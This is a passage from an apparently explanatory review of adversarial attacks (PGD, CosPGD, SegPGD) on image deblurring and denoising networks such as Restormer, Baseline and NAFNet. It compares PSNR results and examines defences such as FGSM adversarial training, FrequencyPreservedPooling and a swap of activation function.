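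The study can't show how much of the non-blind networks' advantage comes from knowing the blur, because only those two networks were trained with noise added to their inputs. Training with noise is evidently not enough on its own to make a network robust, since the deep Wiener network still fell to 11.65 dB under the untargeted attack.

### Restormer, the Baseline network and NAFNet

In their restoration paper, Agnihotri and colleagues attacked three newer deblurring networks, Restormer, Baseline and NAFNet, on the 1,111 test images of GoPro, a dataset of street scenes with realistic motion blur. Baseline is a simplified version of the transformer Restormer, and NAFNet simplifies it further by removing the usual activation functions. Studies of image classifiers had suggested that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether this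 also holds for restoration.

The attacks used the squared error as the loss, a budget of about 8/255 and a step size of 0.01. The table gives the PSNR in dB against the sharp image. The last row is for a NAFNet with adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | CosPGD, 5 | PGD, 10 | CosPGD, 10 | PGD, 20 | CosPGD, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.41 | 11.36 | 9.04 | 9.05 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
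| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 8.71 | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 10.27 | 8.67 | 8.66 | 6.68 | 5.95 | 5.81 |
| NAFNet, hardened | 29.91 | 15.76 | 17.33 | 13.91 | 14.68 | 12.73 | 12.30 |

All the scores are far below 25 dB, the lowest they could fall if the networks only copied the perturbation into their output. After 20 steps Restormer's output is off by 106/255, so the network amplified the perturbation at least 12 times. NAFNet restores clean pictures best of the three but scores lowest after 20 steps, when its output is slightly worse than a uniform grey image. Restormer lost about 1.5 dB between 10 and 20 steps, so a longer attack would probably do more damage.

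Under attack, Restormer and the Baseline network produce ripples around edges, known as ringing, while NAFNet covers the picture with a grid and mixes up its colours.

### Whether the pixel weights help

CosPGD and PGD differ by at most 0.05 dB on Restormer and the Baseline network. This is expected from the published formula, because CosPGD's weights are nearly constant for colour values between 0 and 1. On NAFNet, CosPGD is stronger by 1.6 dB after five steps and 2.0 dB after ten, but by only 0.14 dB after twenty. In the CosPGD paper, Agnihotri and colleagues take this as a sign of the attack's efficiency. NAFNet proved less robust than the Baseline network after three steps of CosPGD, but with PGD this was clear only after twenty.

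The lead is hard to attribute to the weights, which barely vary. Random starting points are also an unlikely cause, since their effect should largely average out over 1,111 images. On the hardened NAFNet the order reverses, with PGD ahead by 1.6 dB after five steps and 0.8 dB after ten. A systematic difference between the NAFNet runs, perhaps in the code or settings, seems a more likely cause than the weights. Repeating the test with the weights fixed at 1 in the CosPGD code would show whether they produce the lead.

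The comparison also included SegPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues classified pixels as correct or wrong by testing whether the restored values equal the reference values. Exact equality is rare when the outputs are decimal numbers, so SegPGD should reduce to PGD with a wasted first iteration. With a squared-error loss, this would be true even if exact matches were common, because a value that matches the reference has no error and therefore no gradient.

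The reported results don't fit this. SegPGD was much weaker than PGD on the Baseline network, but stronger on NAFNet from five iterations onward. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the NAFNet result to SegPGD's use of information from individual pixels, but a test that puts every pixel with an error into the same group provides hardly any.

Rounding might explain the weak result. If the code rounds outputs to 8-bit values before comparing them, some nearly perfect values count as correct. At the second of 20 iterations, values counted as correct have 39 times the weight of the rest. A value off by half an 8-bit step would influence the attack about three times as much as one off by six steps. The attack would waste its early iterations on tiny errors, which contribute little to the squared error. However, rounding doesn't explain why SegPGD beat PGD on NAFNet. CosPGD also beat PGD there,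 although both attacks should be close to PGD on this task, which suggests that something weakened the PGD run.

For denoising, the CosPGD paper uses photographs from five smartphones. On both the Baseline network and NAFNet, PGD and CosPGD were equally effective and SegPGD was weaker. Agnihotri and colleagues observe that the denoising networks seem more robust than the deblurring ones, which fits the idea that denoising requires a network to suppress fine patterns rather than amplify them.

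### Defences and what they cost on clean pictures

The restoration paper's main defence is adversarial training with FGSM on half of each batch. *Beware of Aliases* instead changes how the network shrinks its internal feature maps. If a network shrinks a map by keeping every second value, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, which is called aliasing. FLC pooling, an earlier method, prevents this by removing the high frequencies first. FrequencyPreservedPooling (FP) separates high and low frequencies and learns how to mix them, so the network keeps the detail needed for deblurring.

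Both papers report the PSNR on GoPro after 20 iterations of CosPGD at about 8/255, so their results are comparable.

| Network and change | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 7.59 |
| with FGSM training | 30.25 | 21.58 |
| with FLC pooling | 23.85 | 14.66 |
| with FP | 29.95 | 9.44 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 7.85 |
| with FGSM training | 30.37 | 12.25 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 5.81 |
| with FGSM training | 29.91 | 12.30 |
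| with FP | 31.17 | 4.89 |
| with FP, dropping high frequencies in 30% of calls | 29.37 | 10.78 |

FGSM training worked best on Restormer, which gained 14 dB under attack and lost 1.7 dB on clean images. The Baseline network and NAFNet lost more on clean images and gained much less under attack. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that Restormer's self-attention and larger size help it benefit from the training, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

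By the pass-through calculation, a perturbation copied into the output could lower a clean score of 30.25 dB to about 24.1 dB. The hardened Restormer scored 24.5 dB after five attack steps, which copying alone could explain, but its score of 21.6 dB after twenty steps shows that it amplified the perturbation. The score was still falling, having dropped 1.9 dB between 10 and 20 steps. Half-clean training had also looked effective for segmentation models until longer and more varied attacks broke it, so this defence needs to be tested against such attacks too.

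FLC pooling gained 7 dB under attack but lost 8 dB on clean images because it discards detail that deblurring should restore. FP lost only 2 dB on clean images but gained little on Restormer and made NAFNet worse. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore combined FP with a matching upsampling method. They report that the combination made both networks more robust than FP alone did, with fewer visible artefacts and a slight loss on clean images. For rain removal, the modified Restormer did no better than the original under attacks with few steps but outperformed it as the number of steps grew.

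PSNR doesn't capture all of these differences. In one comparison under PGD, the network with FLC pooling produced visibly more artefacts than FSNet, another deblurring network, although their scores were very similar.

The "easy fix" in the title of the restoration paper is a change of activation function. Agnihotri and colleagues first suspected that NAFNet's grid artefacts came from its "simple gate", which multiplies feature maps together instead of applying an activation function. They tested an intermediate network that combined NAFNet's simplified attention with the Baseline network's smooth activation function, GELU. It produced the same artefacts and fell to 6.0 dB after only five steps, so the gate can't be the only cause.

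Agnihotri and colleagues then replaced GELU with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. This network scored 13.9 dB after five attack steps and 10.3 dB after twenty, with far fewer grid artefacts. It is more robust than the three original networks, but 10.3 dB still corresponds to an error of 78/255. Adding FGSM training raised the score after twenty steps to 21.9 dB, about the same as for the hardened Restormer. Quality on unattacked images suffers, and Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that the restored pictures remain considerably blurry. Some of the gain may come from weaker deblurring, since a network that sharpens less also amplifies the perturbation less.

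### Newer restoration models

Later work extended the attacks to other kinds of restoration. *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* (2024) covers white-box and black-box attacks on models that correct pictures from cameras under a phone's display. Its defence cleans the input before restoration and fine-tunes the restoration network. A white-box attacker would know about the cleaning step, so a fair test must compute gradients through both stages. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (2025) targets networks that can enlarge a picture by any factor, whereas Choi and colleagues attacked networks with a fixed factor of four.

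The results above do not carry over directly to restoration with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the degraded picture. ESRGAN's weakness is some reason to expect diffusion models to be vulnerable too, because they also learn to produce realistic detail that the input lacks. But their output can vary from run to run, so an attacker needs a perturbation that works for many random starts. The pass-through baseline would also have to include the normal difference between two clean runs. Computing gradients through every step takes a lot of computation, and an attacker who uses fewer steps to reduce it, as Gandikota and colleagues did with the learned gradient descent network, may overestimate the model's robustness.
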